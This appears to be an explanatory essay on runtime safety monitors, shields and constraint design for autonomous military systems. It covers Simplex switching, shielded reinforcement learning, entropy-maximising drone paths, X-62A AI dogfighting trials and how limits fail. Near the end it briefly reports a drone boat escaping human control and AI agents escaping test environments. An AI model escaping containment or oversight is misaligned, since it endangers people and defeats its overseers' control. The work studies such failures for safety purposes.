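A monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule. Suppose an uncrewed boat must not cross a line, and it can slow down by at most a = 0.5 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at distance d from the line it is safe only if

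v² ≤ 2ad

At 10 metres per second, the boat needs 100 metres. If it is 80 metres from the line, it has not yet broken the rule, but nothing can prevent it from doing so. The safe set contains only the states from which the boat can keep obeying the rule.

The oldest common design is called Simplex. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), a paper on building such monitors, gives its switching rule as

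u_act = u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C_S, and u_b otherwise

Here x is the present state, u_des is the command that the main controller proposes, and φ predicts the state one moment later if the system carries it out. C_S is the set of safe states. If the predicted state is safe, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes u_b, a command from a backup controller that engineers have verified. A ground vehicle's backup may be to stop, while an aeroplane, which can't stop, may fly in a circle.

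The monitor has to predict only one moment of the main controller's behaviour, so the owner doesn't need to predict the rest. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. They don't treat this as a reason to use an untrustworthy controller, since the monitor is meant to supplement other sources of confidence.

A good monitor should also interfere as little as possible. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Researchers set the timing of the automatic recovery by asking pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they became uncomfortable. A recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last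 moment at which it could prevent a crash.

The monitor also interferes more than necessary if engineers can certify only a small part of the states that are actually safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave the main controller more room by letting a mobile robot switch between several backup controllers, each with its own safe region. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the checks from collisions to whole journeys, testing whether a command would still let the vehicle avoid restricted regions, reach its checkpoints and finish within its remaining budget. A drone would need similar checks to avoid flying so deep into its permitted area that it couldn't leave without crossing forbidden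 ground.

Run-time assurance is harder to apply to the decision to fire. A backup controller can stop a moving boat but not a fired bullet, so the monitor has to act before the shot. It can easily check whether the weapon is inside its area, whether its time has run out and how many shots it has fired. To check whether the target is a tank or a bus, it would have to recognise vehicles itself, which would make it nearly as complex as the controller it supervises.

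### Shields around learned controllers

A program that learns by trial and error may try anything, including actions that would destroy the machine it controls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes putting a verified program, called a shield, between the learner and the world. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose freely and replace only the unsafe choices.

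How a shield handles unsafe actions affects how unpredictable a drone is. Suppose a drone chooses among routes A, B and C with equal probability, and the shield finds that C is unsafe. If the drone draws again from the safe routes, it flies A and B half the time each, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the shield replaces every C with A, the drone flies A two-thirds of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. An enemy might exploit this by making C unsafe and waiting on A. The shield should therefore remove the unsafe actions and leave the final draw to the plan that calculated the odds.

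*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields in small grid worlds. In one, an agent on slippery ground must avoid lava. In another, it must avoid an adversary, and the shield is designed for an adversary that makes the worst moves for the agent. The program computes the shield once, before training, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn how to escape through repeated failure. A worst-case shield requires knowing everything the enemy is able to do, but not predicting what the enemy intends. That knowledge is easy to get on a grid, where the program builds its model from the game's rules, but much harder to get in a war.

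### As unpredictable as the rules allow

Shields and monitors keep a system within limits but don't tell it how to use the freedom that remains. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, show how to find the plan that is hardest to predict among those that follow a given rule. They solve

maximise −Σ P(path) log₂ P(path)
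subject to P(the path obeys φ) ≥ β

The first line is the entropy of the system's path through the world. The rule φ might be "never enter the red areas, and eventually reach the target and stay there", and β is the required probability of obeying it.

Tossing a fair coin at every fork does not always maximise the entropy of a drone's path. Suppose the left branch leads straight to the target, while the right branch leads to a second fork, and both of its branches reach the target. A drone that tosses a coin at each fork takes the three paths with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits of entropy. If it instead goes right two-thirds of the time at the first fork, each path has probability 1/3, and the entropy rises to about 1.58 bits. The method also works for much larger maps, and because the problem is convex, a computer can find the best plan efficiently.

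In one test, an agent that had to finish in the shortest possible time, about 14 steps on average, used only the shortest paths. When it was allowed an average of 60 steps, its paths spread over much more of the map. In another test, the researchers kept the average time at 33 steps and added checkpoints one by one. Each addition lowered the entropy, and an observer needed fewer yes-or-no guesses to follow the agent. The last two tasks forced the agent along an S-shaped path with little room to vary.

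A third test used a randomly generated environment with 200 states, in which even the best plan completed the task only 75% of the time. Lowering β made the agent harder to predict. At β = 0.5, the observer needed about twice as many guesses as against one earlier randomising method. But φ combined reaching the target with avoiding unsafe states, so lowering β to make the agent less predictable may also lead to more unsafe outcomes. A military planner should keep the required probability of avoiding unsafe states as high as achievable and lower only the required probability of completing the mission. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) solves a related problem in which the requirement must be met with probability one. It maximises the uncertainty added per step, which suits a patrol that never ends.

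The observer in these tests guesses but never shoots. Savas and colleagues leave a real opponent to future work, and as the drone's two routes showed, the most random plan may not be the best against him. Their method also gets part of its entropy from chance events in the environment, such as a robot slipping sideways. The owner can't predict these events from a seed, so they make the path less predictable to him too. He can accept this as long as φ holds wherever the robot slips.

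### Learned air-combat agents

American fighter aircraft provide a clear example of unpredictable software inside firm limits. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, where AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another, according to Defence Connect. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, also in simulation.

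DARPA and the US Air Force next had machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres.

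Engineers could change the agents so quickly because the X-62A has automatic safety trips that protect the aircraft from them. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours without running into airworthiness problems. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the trips "protect the airplane very, very well". Although he called the agents "completely unproven", he said no test carried more risk than a normal F-16 flight. The team verified the protection once and could then keep changing the agents, which is the benefit Hobbs and colleagues describe.

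AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots never had to take over, even when the aircraft met at 1,200 mph less than half a mile apart. This is encouraging, but 21 flights are a small sample. If the true takeover rate were 13%, there would still be about a 5% chance of no takeovers in 21 flights. DARPA (2023) also reported that the early flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulated results.

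In April 2026, after a further upgrade had begun, the X-62A flew two test programmes. In one, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso's (2026) *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that the target was a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests typically relied on simulated sensor data. The other programme tested stronger rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits their users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, an Air Force release. The release doesn't report how often the rules had to intervene, which would be the most useful number for judging them.

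In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in war. The published results mostly concern safe flying, where sensors can measure height, speed and distance directly. A rule against shooting friendly aircraft would instead depend on identifying them, which Patriot failed to do in 2003.

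### What limits cost

Removing options can never raise a player's value in a zero-sum game, because whatever he can guarantee with fewer options, he can also guarantee with more by ignoring the extra ones. The question is how much a given limit lowers that guarantee.

In the two-route example, the best plan is to fly A with probability 4/11, which guarantees a 0.58 chance of getting through. To protect the village on route A, the owner might limit A to 20% of flights. If the interceptor covers A, the drone gets through with probability 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it covers B, the probability is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. An enemy who knows about the cap will cover B every night, so the guarantee falls to 0.50. Banning A completely lowers it to 0.40, because the drone must then always fly B.

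| Rule for route A | Guaranteed chance of getting through | Chance per night of coming down on A if the enemy plays his best strategy | The same chance if he always covers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (flown 4/11 of the time) | 0.58 | 15% | 29% |
| At most 20% of flights | 0.50 | 2% | 16% |
| Banned | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |

The cap reduces the expected harm to the village because the drone flies over it less often and the enemy has moved his interceptor to B. But a drone that comes down on the village does as much damage as before, and at 2% per night this would still happen about seven times in a year of nightly flights. Only the ban removes the worst case, and the owner has to decide whether that is worth another ten percentage points.

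A ban on A is also easier to check. A monitor can reject any flight plan that uses A, but a single flight along A doesn't show whether the owner is keeping to 20% on average. If the owner flies A exactly once in every five nights to make compliance easier to check, an enemy who has seen four flights along B will know where to wait on the fifth night.

Some limits do not lower the guaranteed chance of success. Examples are a 40% cap on route A, which the best plan uses only 36% of the time, and a ban on a route that the best plan never uses. An owner can also replace a dangerous option with an acceptable one, because unpredictability requires several useful actions but none that endangers the village. Suppose he bans A but finds a route C over the sea with the same chances as B, which are 0.4 if the interceptor covers the route and 0.8 if not. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin guarantees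 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, slightly more than before the ban.

Enemies can exploit other known limits in the same way. They can keep their tanks just outside the permitted area or wait for the authorised time to run out. If a drone is allowed only one attack and can't tell a tank from nine decoys beside it, it has only a 10% chance of hitting the tank. The owner can keep each mission's limits secret and vary them, although a captured drone may reveal them. Limits that are set by a treaty or obvious from the aircraft's size are hard to keep secret.

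When two states both want to avoid war, visible limits can be an advantage, because a rival that can see a patrol drone carries no weapons has less reason to strike first. A software limit would be much less reassuring because the rival can't see it.

### Where limits fail

A limit on area does not prevent a drone from attacking the wrong target inside that area. If a bus drives into the permitted area and the software misidentifies it as a rocket launcher, the drone can destroy the bus while obeying every limit on place, time and number of shots. The owner has unintentionally allowed attacks on anything the software identifies as a launcher. Such errors can be hard for a person to anticipate. Scharre cites an experiment in which neural networks identified images resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

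Limits can also fail when sensors give wrong information. An enemy who sends false satellite signals may shift a drone's calculated position by 5 km, and the drone will then stay inside the wrong area. Hobbs and colleagues note that if an F-16's navigation system wrongly showed the aircraft upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the sensors and set the system not to act if a supporting part had failed. This prevents a dangerous maneuver but leaves the aircraft without protection until the fault clears. All the mathematical guarantees also assume an accurate model of the machine, and they no longer hold if the real machine behaves differently enough.

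Several systems can each obey their limits and still cause an accident together. Two drones whose backup plan is to climb may both climb into the same airspace. A hundred drones with one permitted shot each can make a hundred attacks on the same convoy. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are eventually inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly.

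Perrow's main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another automatic safety device opened a valve to relieve the pressure and then failed to close it, so cooling water escaped. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. The relief valve, a safety feature, became part of the accident. Monitors added to a weapon can likewise fail or interact badly with its other parts, which is a good reason to keep them few and simple.

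Finally, the owner may lose control altogether. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes in a recent US Navy test and capsized a tug. The Coast Guard rescued the tug's captain. The article, which argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, describes the accident in one sentence and gives no cause, so it can't show which limit failed. The accident does illustrate that an unarmed system can be dangerous. At 15 metres per second, a boat covers 2.7 km in three minutes. Limiting it to half that speed during tests would halve the distance and reduce the energy of a collision by three-quarters.

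In 2026 AI developers also disclosed that software agents had escaped test environments built to contain them, so such software barriers may fail. A fuel cut-off that the boat's main computer can't override can work even if that computer malfunctions, but a person or a separate sensor still has to trigger it before the boat reaches the tug.
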